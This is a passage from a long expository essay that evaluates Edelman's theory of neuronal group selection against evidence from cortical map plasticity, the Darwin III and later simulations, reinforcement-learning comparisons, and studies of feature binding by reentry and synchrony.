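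Groups of this kind formed spontaneously in the simulation and repeated their sequences with millisecond precision despite noise. They grew, had measurable lifespans, and could persist while individual synapses appeared and disappeared. When the researchers stimulated one place with coherent input, receptive fields shifted much as they do in animals.

To check whether the groups arose by chance, the researchers also counted them after randomly shuffling the strengths of the synapses. They concluded that activity had produced the groups by changing the synapses. This is good evidence of self-organization, but it also means that the activity started from a varied stock of connections and delays, not from finished groups.

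The 2004 model also changed what counts as a group. Edelman's 1993 argument was about neighboring cells that share a receptive field. Groups in the 2004 model were identified by their connections and the timing of their firing, so a sharp border in a map is not evidence for them.

### Inputs that were already there

Merzenich and colleagues thought the borders moved because existing inputs became more or less effective. In cats, a drug that blocks inhibition enlarged receptive fields in the paw's map about eightfold, revealing inputs that were present but too weak to make the cells fire. Single axons from the thalamus can spread over more than 2 mm of area 3b, which would explain why borders move a millimeter or so and then stop. The team estimated that neurons at one spot can come to respond to any location across at least a third of the hand, which gives hundreds to thousands of possible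 receptive fields. They called the inputs behind these fields a "repertoire".

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, use the same fact to argue that the cortex does not reorganize at all. By reorganization they mean that an area receives a new input, performs a new computation and thereby affects behavior. They point out that when experimenters cut a monkey's median nerve, most of the changes mapped on day 144 were already noticeable on day 0. Skin on the back of the hand could activate the silenced zone at once, so the inputs from that skin must already have been there. But the receptive fields were large and disorderly at first, and became more precise over weeks and months.

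Makin and Krakauer also think that the usual way of drawing maps exaggerates the change. It assigns each point to the finger that drives it most and ignores weaker responses to the others. In one brain imaging study, researchers blocked the nerves of people's index fingers, and the thumb and middle finger appeared to take over the index finger's territory. But when the researchers left the index finger out of the comparison in scans from before the block, the map was statistically identical to the one made during the block.

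This is a serious problem for studies of amputation and nerve cuts, because the injury removes one of the competing inputs from the comparison. It is less of a problem for the fingertip experiment, in which inputs from the same fingers competed before and after training, or for the experiment on joined fingers, which kept their nerve supply. Makin and Krakauer accept that experience can strengthen or weaken existing inputs, but deny that it gives an area a new function.

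Edelman's theory requires only the part that they accept. Selection needs variants that exist before the signal arrives, and hidden inputs meet that condition better than newly grown connections would. But unmasking on day 0 can't be selection by experience, because the animal has had almost no experience since the injury. The slow sharpening of receptive fields and the growth of trained fingertips' territory are better evidence. Even there, the variants that gain strength may be only synapses rather than groups of neurons. Buonomano and Merzenich (1998), in *Cortical Plasticity*, describe a standard explanation in which synapses strengthen between neurons that fire together, which doesn't require groups to compete.

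Experiential selection is also supposed to favor changes that help the animal. Makin and Krakauer cite studies in which people who had lost a finger were no better at detecting faint touches or fine detail with the neighboring fingers. If those fingers gained cortical territory, the extra territory seems to have helped little.

### Scans before and after amputation

Later researchers reported much larger shifts than those in the finger studies. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts how Tim Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm. The arm's entire territory in the cortex had come to respond to the face, a shift of 10 to 14 mm. Branches that spread 2 mm within the cortex can't account for that. Brain scans of human amputees also seemed to show the face taking over the hand's territory, but those studies compared amputees with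 other people rather than with themselves before surgery.

*Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had lost an arm decades earlier still had maps of the individual missing fingers in their brains. The study could not show whether those maps had changed since the amputation.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, therefore scanned the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they found 18 candidates who were about to lose a hand or arm, but only three completed the study. They scanned each of the three twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One had a further scan after a year and a half and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans over a similar six-month period. In the scanner,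 participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or curled their toes. After surgery, the three attempted the same finger movements with their phantom fingers, which they could all feel and move at will.

The hand's activity stayed in the same place. For each finger, the pattern of activity before surgery correlated with the pattern six months afterward, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.91. The researchers also trained a computer program to recognize finger movements from the scans made before surgery. At each participant's final scan, it identified phantom movements with accuracies of about 90, 67 and 89 percent, all above chance. The participant with the lowest score had already had poor control of the hand before losing it. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand's territory, even after five years. Lip activity in that territory was no higher in 26 other amputees,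 who had lost a hand or arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

The before-and-after design makes this strong evidence against a large takeover by the face in adults, although the study included only three people. It is much weaker evidence about the small shifts in the monkeys. The scanner recorded activity in cubes 2 mm wide, and the researchers then blurred the data slightly, so they could easily have missed a border that moved by less than a millimeter. The two methods also measure different things. Merzenich's team recorded which skin could make neurons fire, whereas an attempt to move a phantom finger can activate the map through signals from elsewhere in the brain. Schone and colleagues suggest that such signals maintain the map. They also conclude that plasticity driven by lost input is marginal in adults, but three people and this method are not enough to establish that.

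The result still fits poorly with the idea that competition among signals from the skin continually sets the borders. If it did, an area that receives nothing from the skin for five years should lose space to its neighbors. Edelman could answer that the competition includes signals from other maps, which would fit his emphasis on reentry. But the more these internal signals stabilize the map, the less current touch can explain where its borders lie.

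### Evidence for groups as units

Better recordings have given more support to the claim that neurons act together than to the claim that groups compete. Izhikevich (2006) cites synchronous firing in the visual cortex and precisely timed firing across several neurons as signs of functional groups, and notes that stimuli or an animal's behavior can trigger these patterns. None of these recordings shows one group gaining strength at the expense of another.

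Some of the boundaries between groups have also become less certain. Edelman listed ocular dominance columns, the stripes of visual cortex that favor one eye or the other, among the anatomical patterns that support groups. Makin and Krakauer point out that many neurons in these columns respond to both eyes. In one high-resolution scan of a human brain, most points responded almost equally to both eyes, and clear stripes appeared only after the researchers classified every point as left or right. An electrode that records several cells at once could similarly hide a mixture of responses at the borders of the hand's map.

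An experiment on mouse whiskers that Makin and Krakauer describe comes closer to a test because it distinguished individual cells. Each whisker has its own small territory in the touch cortex, called a barrel, but the upper layers of a barrel also contain cells that prefer neighboring whiskers. Researchers destroyed one barrel and then plucked every whisker except the one it had served, so the mouse had to rely on that whisker. Cells in the surrounding barrels that already preferred it responded more strongly, but no additional cells switched to it. This looks like selection because experience amplified existing variants. But the favored cells were mixed in with cells that preferred other whiskers, which is closer to Edelman's "salt and pepper" than to a group with a border.

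## Darwin III: categories learned from movement and value, without labels

Edelman's theory requires that experience favor changes that help the animal, but the monkey experiments could not show how a brain identifies those changes. According to the theory, inborn circuits called value systems do this. These circuits are hard to isolate in a living brain, so Edelman's group built some into a simulated animal, Darwin III, and then removed them to see what it could still learn.

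Reeke, Sporns and Edelman (1990), in *Synthetic neural modeling*, presented Darwin III as the latest of three simulations. Darwin I simulated how a system can recognize patterns by selecting among degenerate circuits, and Darwin II introduced units with some properties of neuronal groups. Darwin III added a body, so its movements could change what it sensed.

### The body and its networks

Darwin III stays in one place and has one movable eye and an arm with four joints. The arm has touch sensors at its tip and angle sensors in its joints. Objects of various shapes move across a flat, simulated world. One random number generator chooses and moves the objects, while a second, independent one supplies the creature's initial neural activity.

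Edelman and Reeke's patent, *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, describes an automaton of the same design. It has 5,747 neurons of 62 types, joined by 153,252 connections. The designers decided which networks connect to which, but many connections start with random strengths.

The network that moves the eye includes a map modeled on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that guides eye movements. Cells in this map inhibit one another strongly, so only one object at a time can attract the eye. Each of the map's 256 excitatory cells connects to all 36 motor cells, nine for each direction of movement. A separate value network receives input from the whole visual field, with extra inputs from the central 15 percent and the central 3 percent, so its cells respond most strongly to an object in the middle. To implement the rule that seeing is better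 than not seeing, this network strengthens the connections that produce movements that center an object.

Reaching is harder, because an arm with four joints can touch the same point in many different postures. The target's position doesn't determine how each joint should move, so an engineer has to add further constraints. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had pointed out this problem.

Darwin III tries out gestures produced by a network modeled on the motor cortex, at first partly at random. A second value network receives images of the hand and the object in overlapping maps and fires strongly only when the two are close together. If a gesture brings the hand closer to the object, the connections linking that gesture to the positions of the arm and the object grow stronger. Another circuit, modeled on the cerebellum, learns to block unhelpful gestures just before they happen. Edelman's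 plots show the tip of the arm moving in many directions before training and toward the target afterward.

This is a fairly clear case of selection among movements, because the gestures occur before anything favors them. But as in the Stroop model, learning also changes the underlying connections, so the simulation's success doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from selection.

### From seeing an object to swatting it

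A trained creature's encounter with an object goes through six stages.

1. An object enters the visual field. The eye turns until the object is in the center and then follows it.
2. The arm reaches out. When its tip makes contact, touch signals suppress further reaching, and the arm straightens into a fixed posture in which only the shoulder moves.
3. The tip traces the object's edge. It starts in random directions, but when the pressure differs across the touch sensors, the arm tends to move at right angles to that difference, which carries it along the edge. If the pressure drops because the tip is wandering off, the arm tends to move back.
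4. Meanwhile, one network responds to combinations of visual features, such as stripes. Another responds to signals from the joints. Some of its cells fire when the shoulder keeps moving in one direction, as it does along a smooth edge, and others fire when the direction keeps changing, as it does along a bumpy one.
5. A trigger network detects that the trace is producing nothing new. It re-excites the visual and joint-sense cells that were recently active, and the two networks exchange signals.
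6. If the object is both striped and bumpy, the combined activity sets off a reflex that swings the arm and swats the object away.

Edelman and Reeke used a fixed posture in the second stage to reduce the training needed for tracing, but they expected a real robot to learn tracing with all its joints.

The whole loop is an example of global mapping. A touch sensor receives only the pressure at one spot at any moment, so it cannot register that an object is bumpy. The creature detects bumpiness from how its shoulder changes direction as the arm follows the edge. It therefore has to move to detect it, and its sensory and motor maps both take part in the categorization.

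However, Edelman and Reeke also describe a version without an arm, in which a second visual network detects whole contours and supplies signals like the ones the joints would have supplied. Movement is thus only one way to get the second set of signals, so Darwin III only weakly supports Edelman's broader claim that perception depends on action.

Its evidence for reentry is limited in a similar way. The cells that start the response fire only when they receive input from both the visual and joint-sense networks. Two one-way connections onto these cells could also single out objects that are both striped and bumpy, so successful categorization doesn't show that the two networks have to signal to each other.

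### Fifty-five objects

The researchers presented Darwin III with 55 objects, eight times each, and recorded how often it swatted at each one. According to Edelman, its responses divided the objects into two classes, one of bumpy, striped objects of various shapes and the other of objects that were smooth or had no stripes.

Eight trials per object give a reasonable check on consistency. If the creature had swatted at random, with a 50% chance on each trial, it would have treated only about one object in 128 the same way all eight times.

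No two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, because chance affected how their synapses changed. Their behavior still tended to converge in the directions that their value networks and bodies favored. When the researchers removed the value networks, the behavior no longer converged.

Edelman took this to mean that categorization depends on value without being specified by it. The patent's list of connections helps explain how, since it assigns value signals to the networks that move the eye and the arm but not to those that respond to stripes and bumps. Without value, the creature doesn't learn to look at an object and reach it, so the later stages get little input. Edelman and Reeke add that value could tune which category triggers a response.

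### The value rule

The learning rule has to deal with a delay. By the time an object's image reaches the center of the eye, the cells that caused the eye to move may have stopped firing. Each connection therefore keeps a temporary trace of its recent activity, which Edelman and Reeke call a "modifying substance". Leaving aside the limits on a connection's strength, the change in the connection from cell j to cell i is

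Δcᵢⱼ = δ × (sᵢ − θ_I) × (mᵢⱼ − θ_J) × (v − θ_V) × R.

Here sᵢ is the recent activity of the receiving cell, mᵢⱼ is the amount of modifying substance at the connection, and v is the value signal. Each has its own threshold, θ. The factor δ sets the speed of learning, and R selects among variants of the rule.

Suppose δ is 0.1, R is 1 and all three thresholds are 0.1. The receiving cell's activity is 0.6, the trace has decayed to 0.5, and a value signal of 0.4 arrives. The connection grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006. If the receiving cell were silent, the first bracket would be −0.1, and the connection would weaken by 0.0012. If the value signal equaled its threshold, the connection would not change.

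In the equation, value multiplies every change that it governs, so a creature without value networks could hardly have learned to look and reach. Removing these networks confirms that the simulation depends on value, but an animal's brain might learn by a different rule.

The value signal also measures change. At each step, the simulation measures a quantity such as the activity of a value network or the distance between the hand and an object. It subtracts the previous measurement, then scales and smooths the difference. An object therefore produces a strong signal when it moves from the edge of the visual field to the center, but soon produces none if it stays there.

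Later models still use rules of this kind. In the model from the 2022 paper *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, some synapses store a trace whenever the neurons on either side fire close together in time. The trace is positive if the sending neuron fired first and negative if it fired second. It affects the synapse only if a reward or punishment arrives before the trace expires.

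### An innate signal and a prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Many of its methods rely on a prediction error,

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total future reward the program expected in the previous situation, and V(s′) is what it expects in the new one. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

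Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1 for simplicity. After enough training, the program predicts a reward of 1 from the light alone, so V(s) = 1. When the juice arrives, r = 1, and no more is predicted, so V(s′) = 0. The prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An innate value signal that responds to the taste of juice doesn't subtract an expectation, so it fires as strongly as on the first day.

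| Event, after training | Innate value signal | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on unexpectedly | 0 | 1 |
| The juice arrives as expected | 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

This difference affects what an animal should learn next. Suppose a sound now accompanies the light and the same juice follows. With a prediction error of zero at the juice, the program learns nothing about the sound. With an innate signal, synapses that respond to the sound are active shortly before a valued event, so they grow stronger. In such experiments, animals often learn little about the added sound, an effect called blocking, which the simple value rule doesn't predict.

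Darwin III's value signal is similar in form to a reinforcement learner's prediction error. With no reward at the current step and γ equal to 1, the prediction error becomes V(s′) − V(s), a difference between successive values. Darwin III's value signal is also a difference between successive measurements. But a reinforcement learner revises V as it learns, whereas Darwin III's designers fixed what the creature measures, so it still gets the full signal for centering an object however many times it has done so before.

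Montague and Sejnowski (1994) proposed a "predictive" learning rule for the brain's diffuse neuromodulatory systems, the kind of system in which Edelman located value. They argued that rules based on coincidence are mostly insensitive to the exact order of signals, although animals are highly sensitive to it. This criticism applies only partly to Darwin III's rule, because its trace marks activity that came before the valued event. But the rule gives the creature no way to register that an expected event has not occurred.

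### A value system that learns

Friston, Tononi and colleagues removed one of these limits in *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994). In their model, the value signal modifies both the connections that produce behavior and those that lead into the value system, so a cue that was neutral at first can acquire value.

When the light precedes the juice, the light's connections to the value system are active just before the juice sets off an innate response, so the value rule strengthens them. Eventually the light activates the value system without any juice. The light can then lead to the strengthening of other connections in the same way, including those of a sound that precedes it. Psychologists call this second step second-order conditioning.

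The model first learned to turn its eye toward a visual stimulus, and it learned better when the connections to the value system could change. Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, says the researchers compared the intact model with a version in which they had cut that modifiable input. In a second-order test, the model learned to distinguish sounds even though no innate reward directly followed them. It did so even when the researchers added slight negative reinforcement, so an acquired value could outweigh a mild innate penalty. The model's responses to valuable cues also grew stronger, and the value system's responses transferred from one sense to another.

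*Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* reports a similar effect in a later model, Darwin V. The model started with innate responses to the "taste" of objects and learned to approach striped objects and avoid those with blobs by sight alone. When the researchers disabled acquired value, the value signal no longer transferred from the taste of an object to the sight of it beforehand.

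Dopamine neurons offer a biological comparison. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that the firing of many of these cells in monkeys followed the pattern of a prediction error. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice and responded little to the juice itself. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

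Acquired value explains the new response to the cue, but a model also needs a way to cancel the response to the juice. Darwin III's use of changes in value could do this. Suppose the light raises the value measurement from 0 to 1 and keeps it there until the juice arrives. The measurement then stays at 1, so the change is 0. If no juice comes, the measurement falls to 0 and the change is −1, like the drop in the dopamine cells' firing. The match is imperfect because the measurement would also fall once the animal had swallowed the juice, but a value system that learns and measures change still comes close to computing a prediction error.

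Newer findings make it harder to treat dopamine as a single signal. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, tracks how unexpected an action is rather than how much reward it brings. They proposed that this signal strengthens actions an animal often repeats in a given situation. Edelman allowed for several value systems, so he could accommodate different signals in different places. But a signal that does not depend on how well things turn out is not value in his sense, even if it influences which synapses change.

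Damage to different parts of an animal's brain can affect first-order and second-order conditioning separately. This is some evidence that innate and acquired value have separate mechanisms, since a single prediction error that handles both would explain the finding less easily.

### Is value a reward signal under another name?

No outside observer computes an error for the finished simulation, but the designers chose what its value networks would respond to. One possible measurement in the patent is the distance between the hand and the object, which an engineer would call the error in reaching. The creature is self-contained because this measurement is made inside it, but the designers still decided that a small distance is good.

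Edelman answered that evolution makes this choice in animals. He called values arbitrary, meaning that they could differ between species, and held that they reflect traits that helped an animal's ancestors survive. A reward function can represent the same facts. If a programmer assigns a positive reward to food because hungry animals seek it, the reward has the same source in both accounts. The 1994 model complicates this answer because experience can change what activates a value system after evolution has set its starting point.

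A reward function usually defines a task, because the program is designed to maximize its total reward. The value rule has no such explicit aim. It strengthens whatever was active before a valued event, which can entrench a mediocre habit. Suppose a creature makes movement A eight times, receiving a value of 0.5 each time, and movement B twice, receiving 0.9 each time. If each movement is strengthened in proportion to the value that follows, A gains 4.0 in total and B only 1.8, although B is better. Many reinforcement-learning methods avoid this by subtracting the average reward, here 0.58, so that A loses 0.64 in total and B gains 0.64. Darwin III's fixed threshold, θ_V, could have the same effect, but only if the designers happened to set it near the average.

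Even so, Edelman and Reeke sometimes described value as something to optimize. They suggested that a value scheme could penalize the energy used to move a limb, so that the system would find movements that use as little energy as possible. This is an optimization task, even if the rule doesn't guarantee the best solution.

The value signal multiplies the change in connection strength, so a strong signal produces more learning than a weak one. In the reaching network, a negative signal weakens connections that a positive one would strengthen. The signal is the same for all the connections it reaches, and which of them change depends on their own recent activity. It carries no information about what strength each connection should have. Many simple forms of reinforcement learning share this property, whereas reward-trained language models use a score to compute a separate adjustment for each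 weight.

Value in Darwin III is therefore best understood as a reward signal without a learned prediction. Calling it value usefully emphasizes that animals inherit it and that it reaches many synapses at once. But reward-based methods include the same kind of learning, and the 1994 paper discusses how value-dependent learning relates to models of reinforcement learning.

### How much the designers supplied

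Darwin III learned without labels in the ordinary sense, since nobody gave it a list of correct answers, but the classes it formed correspond closely to the detectors its designers built in. The visual network has cells for lines in four orientations. Edelman and Reeke note that a designer can choose such cells to suit the features likely to matter for sorting the objects. The joint-sense network has separate cells for smooth and bumpy edges, and the swatting reflex responds to one particular combination of stripes and bumps.

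Edelman acknowledged part of this problem. The independent random numbers were meant to avoid steering the creature's behavior, but he wrote that decisions made while designing the networks and objects together could have accidentally introduced a bias. He also conceded that the creature was hard to compare with laboratory animals because its world was simple.

Darwin III's built-in detectors can be defended on the grounds that evolution equips animals with detectors too, and Edelman's theory allows an organism to inherit some of its criteria for dividing up the world. But they limit what the test supports. It shows that built-in detectors and learned movements can together produce consistent responses without a program for each object, but not that selection can create a category the designers hadn't anticipated. A stronger test would have let someone else choose the objects after the designers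 had finished the networks.

The group's later robots dealt with real objects instead of a simplified world, beginning with NOMAD, a wheeled device that learned to sort colored blocks by how much light they reflected. But value now served partly as a label. NOMAD's value signals came from touching the blocks with a conductive snout, much as Darwin V's came from taste. Both robots learned to associate these good-or-bad signals with an object's appearance. Animals learn about food in much the same way, so this is realistic, but the sorting depended on outside guidance.

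Stepanik (2023), in *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols*, did without value and movement as well as labels. His model has 49,961 small groups of neurons, each with random connections that make it settle into certain patterns of activity. A group counts as recognizing a letter if it settles quickly when the letter appears. Groups that respond strongly copy some of their connection strengths to their neighbors, which Edelman's theory doesn't include. Before training, about 85 percent of the letters already matched a stable pattern in at least one group. After training, most groups had a letter as a stable pattern, and a second layer of 250 groups had learned almost the whole alphabet.

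Repetition was enough for this model to learn, but its task was easier because each letter always appeared as the same pattern on a grid of 16 squares. The model never had to separate an object from its surroundings or group different patterns together. Stepanik also chose which 26 of the 65,536 possible patterns to repeat, and measured success by how many of them the model learned.

Current self-supervised vision models handle far more varied images than Darwin III did. In Meta's DINO series, for example, a network and a slowly updated copy of it receive different crops of the same picture, and training adjusts the network so that its output matches the copy's. The network learns features that distinguish many kinds of objects, even though it has no built-in detectors for stripes or bumps. Its designers still influence what it learns, because they choose the pictures and decide which changes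 the network should ignore.

These models are much better evidence than Darwin III that useful visual categories can form without labels. They have no body or value system, which suggests that this kind of categorization requires neither. But Edelman defined perceptual categories as kinds that are useful to the organism. A vision model has no needs that could make one grouping more useful to it than another, so people usually decide what its features are good for, often by training a small classifier on labeled examples.

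## Simulated visual cortex: binding features by reentry

Edelman's group tested reentry more directly in simulations of visual cortex than in Darwin III, which did not show that its networks had to signal to each other. In these models, separate areas respond to color, shape and motion, and the network must link the features that belong to the same object.

### The binding problem

Suppose an animal sees a red cross moving left and a green square moving right. Cells for red and green fire in its color area, cells for crosses and squares fire in its shape area, and cells for leftward and rightward movement fire in its motion area. The same cells would fire if the cross were green and the square red. Red can go with either shape and either direction, so four different scenes produce the same activity. The binding problem is how a brain tells such scenes apart.

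A brain could have a dedicated cell for every combination of features, but it would need a great many. Ten colors, ten shapes and ten directions require 30 kinds of cells if the brain handles them separately and 1,000 if it handles them together. Attention could instead select one place at a time and join the features there. Edelman wanted a solution that needed no executive area to direct it and worked within 50 to 500 milliseconds, his estimate of the time available for integration.

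Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the brain uses timing to bind features. The cells for red, cross and leftward fire together, and those for green, square and rightward fire together at other moments. Although all six kinds of cells are active, their timing indicates which features belong to the same object. Edelman's group adopted this idea and tried to show that reentry could produce the timing.

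### Contours that are not in the image

The group's first large model of this kind addressed the simpler problem of how areas with different specialties reach a common response. In *Integration of distributed cortical systems by reentry* (1989), Finkel and Edelman simulated three visual areas with more than 222,000 units and 8.5 million connections. One area responded mainly to the orientation of edges, another to motion, and a third to occlusion boundaries, where a nearer surface hides part of a farther one.

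The model responded to illusory contours. For example, when three black disks each have a wedge missing and the wedges face one another, people see a white triangle covering parts of the disks, with edges that run across blank paper. An area that detects occlusion can register the aligned wedges as the edge of a covering surface and signal this to the orientation area, where cells can then respond to an edge that isn't in the image. Edelman called reentry "constructive" partly because it produces new responses like this. Signals between areas can also suppress a response in one area that conflicts with the others.

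The model shows that visual areas can settle on a joint interpretation without a master map. It is weaker evidence that they need reentry to do so, because Rüdiger von der Heydt and his colleagues explained illusory contours using only one-way connections, which combine signals from cells that respond to the ends of lines.

### Linking groups by correlated firing

The next models used the timing of neuronal firing to bind features. In a 1989 simulation by Olaf Sporns and colleagues, a long bar moved across the field of view, and neuronal groups that responded to different parts of it began to fire together. When two short bars separated by a gap moved along the same line at the same speed, the firing of groups that responded to different bars was no longer correlated.

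Sporns, Tononi and Edelman (1991), in *Modeling perceptual grouping and figure-ground segregation by means of active reentrant connections*, extended the model to more crowded scenes. In one, several bars moved together against a background of bars moving at random. The groups responding to the coherent bars quickly began to oscillate in step, although each group's connections reached across only a small part of the figure. Correlation therefore had to spread from neighbor to neighbor.

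Binding in the simulation depended on synapses that change strength very quickly. When two groups happened to fire together, the connection between them briefly grew stronger, making them more likely to do so again. Fixed connections would tend to synchronize neighboring groups across the figure's border too. With fast changes, a connection has a strong effect only while the groups at both ends are responding in a similar way. Unlike the lasting changes that Edelman called experiential selection, these have to disappear when the next scene arrives.

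The hardest test used two identical patterns of vertical bars that overlapped and moved in different directions, so only their motion could separate them. In one 20-millisecond stretch, groups responding to the pattern moving right were active for about 10 milliseconds. They then stopped firing, and groups responding to the other pattern fired.

To measure such timing, researchers use a cross-correlogram. Let x(t) be 1 if one cell fires in millisecond t and 0 if it doesn't, and let y(t) be the same for another cell. The correlogram counts how often the second cell fires τ milliseconds after the first:

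C(τ) = Σₜ x(t) × y(t + τ).

Suppose cells A and B both fire at 5, 25, 45, 65 and 85 milliseconds, and cell C fires at 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 milliseconds. For A and B, C(0) = 5. For A and C, C(0) = 0 and C(10) = 5. All three cells have the same firing rate, so counting spikes would not show that A belongs with B.

A peak at zero can also appear because the stimulus starts both cells firing at the same moment on every trial. Researchers check for this by pairing one cell's record from one trial with the other cell's record from a different trial. Any correlation that remains comes from the stimulus's timing, and any additional correlation between records from the same trial comes from events within that trial. Sporns and colleagues made this comparison using correlograms averaged over ten trials. Some of the correlograms covered activity between 201 and 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared,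 which is within Edelman's time limit.

The models grouped bars by proximity, similarity, continuity and common motion, as people do according to the Gestalt psychologists. When the researchers disrupted the reentrant connections, the correlations between neuronal groups disappeared. Edelman suggested that reentry was the neural basis of the Gestalt laws. But the designers chose which neuronal groups to connect, and connections between nearby groups with similar preferences favor grouping by proximity and similarity. The models are therefore better evidence that reentry can carry out Gestalt grouping than that it explains why brains group things this way.

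### Nine areas without a master

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1992), in *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas*, addressed the full binding problem. Their model had nine visual areas in three streams, for form, color and motion, with reentrant connections within and between areas. It also had a reward system and a motor system that produced simulated eye movements. No single area received the results of all the others and directed their activity.

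The model learned to look toward a preferred object when several were present, wherever that object appeared. In the scene with the cross and the square, a network of this type could learn to look at the red cross as follows:

1. Early areas keep track of position. Cells for redness and for the edges of a cross respond to the same place, and their connections pull them into step.
2. Higher areas respond to a cross anywhere in the scene, so their activity doesn't indicate where it is. They exchange signals with the early cells that drive them and fall into step with those cells.
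3. The cells for green, for squares and for rightward motion form a second set that fires at other moments.
4. Looking at the red cross brings reward, which strengthens the connections to the motor system from cells that fire together in response to it. Later, the same joint firing turns the eye toward the cross.

Edelman concluded that reentry and temporal correlation were sufficient to solve the binding problem. They were sufficient in this model, which had a limited set of objects, all drawn at the same scale. Binding still depended heavily on position, because position determined which features could become temporally correlated.

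In *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues tried to overcome the limits of the 1992 model with a robot called Darwin VIII. Its simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. As the robot moved, objects changed in size and position in its view. The robot had an inborn preference for a certain sound, which it heard when it saw a red diamond. It learned from this pairing to turn toward the diamond and ignore distracters that shared some of its features, such as a green diamond.

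Each unit in Darwin VIII had a firing rate and a phase, a number for when it fired relative to the others. Units responding to the red diamond shared one phase, and units responding to the green diamond shared another. When the researchers cut certain reentrant connections at different stages of the experiment, the robot could no longer successfully tell the objects apart. They concluded that the robot needed both reentry and synchrony to do this.

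The lesions support the claim about reentry better than the claim about synchrony. Cutting a connection prevents two areas from synchronizing, but it also removes every other influence they have on each other. Scrambling the phases while leaving the connections in place would be a better test of synchrony. The designers also built phase into every unit and into the rules for how units affect one another, so the robot's success cannot show that real neurons use timing this way.

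### Recordings from cats

Gray and Singer's recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which Edelman used as evidence for neuronal groups, also gave the timing hypothesis its main early support. A single object could produce correlated oscillations at about 40 cycles per second in two separate visual areas. Two different objects presented at once each produced an independent pattern of correlation. Distant groups also fired with almost no lag between them, a result the models reproduced.

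This absence of lag could arise because the two groups excite each other or because both receive the same rhythm from elsewhere. In 1991, Andreas Engel, Singer and colleagues found correlated oscillations between the two halves of the cat's brain, and the correlations disappeared after they cut the corpus callosum. A shared rhythm from deeper in the brain should have survived the cut, so the result is good evidence that synchrony between the hemispheres depends on direct connections between them.

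Evidence from the corpus callosum doesn't show that perception depends on synchrony. Edelman and Gally remark that people and animals without an intact callosum are nearly normal in most respects. After surgeons cut the callosum, patients often have trouble comparing objects on opposite sides of their field of view, which suggests that the connection matters for joining the two halves of a scene. But like the lesions in Darwin VIII, the surgery removes all the signals that the fibers carry, so it can't isolate the effect of synchrony.

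### Is synchrony only a by-product?

In a detailed 1999 critique, the neurophysiologists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued that the hypothesis of binding by synchrony describes a sign of binding without explaining how the brain computes it. To synchronize the cells that respond to red and to a cross, the visual system must already have worked out that the two features belong together. The reentrant models partly answer this objection, because grouping and synchrony arise together in them, from connections between cells that respond to nearby or similar things. This answer is less convincing for objects whose parts don't look alike.

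Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that a cortical neuron could detect synchrony among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active inputs that each fire 40 times per second at random moments. It receives about 400 spikes in any 10-millisecond window, give or take about 20 by chance. If 50 of the inputs belong to one object and fire together, the total rises to about 430, which is hard to distinguish from chance. But if the neuron sums its inputs over only 1 millisecond, the same event raises the total from about 40 to about 88. The objection is therefore weaker if cortical neurons sum their inputs over shorter periods, and physiologists disagree about how long those periods are.

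Synchrony might also be a by-product of strong connections between neurons, which make them likely to fire together whether or not any other part of the brain uses the coincidence. Researchers have tested this by making parts of an image flicker in or out of step and checking whether people's grouping changes. Daniel Kiper, Karl Gegenfurtner and Movshon found no effect in 1996, while Marius Usher and Nick Donnelly found in 1998 that synchronized flicker helped people group elements. Neither result is decisive, because these studies controlled the timing of the stimulus rather than that of cortical cells.

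The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema has argued, most recently in a 2023 paper, that neurons mark features as belonging together by firing faster. He and his colleagues trained monkeys to follow one of two curves with their attention and recorded from their visual cortex. Cells responding to the relevant curve fired more strongly than cells responding to the other, but in a 2004 study the synchrony between cells was unrelated to which pieces of curve belonged together. This is more direct evidence against binding by synchrony than the doubts about detecting it, because the animals were performing a grouping task.

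The main weakness of the rate account is that an increase in firing can mark only one object at a time. If the cells for red, cross, green and square all fire faster, their firing rates don't show which color belongs with which shape. Roelfsema accepts that binding of this kind takes time and attention. People who glimpse several colored letters while attending to something else sometimes report the color of one letter with the shape of another, which gives his view some support. Defenders of synchrony reply that rate and timing may work together, because inputs that arrive at the same moment are more likely to make the next cell fire. On this view, synchrony helps produce the increases in firing that Roelfsema measured.

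Edelman could give up synchrony and still keep reentry. In Roelfsema's account, the extra firing spreads along a curve through connections within a visual area and feedback from higher areas. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* (2025) uses a hierarchy of visual areas with feedback between them to simulate this gradual spread, including how its speed varies along the curve. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* reviews phenomena that one-way processing fails to explain. In one study, monkeys judged a visual target that a later stimulus could mask, and the same cells seemed to take part in early and late stages of the judgment.

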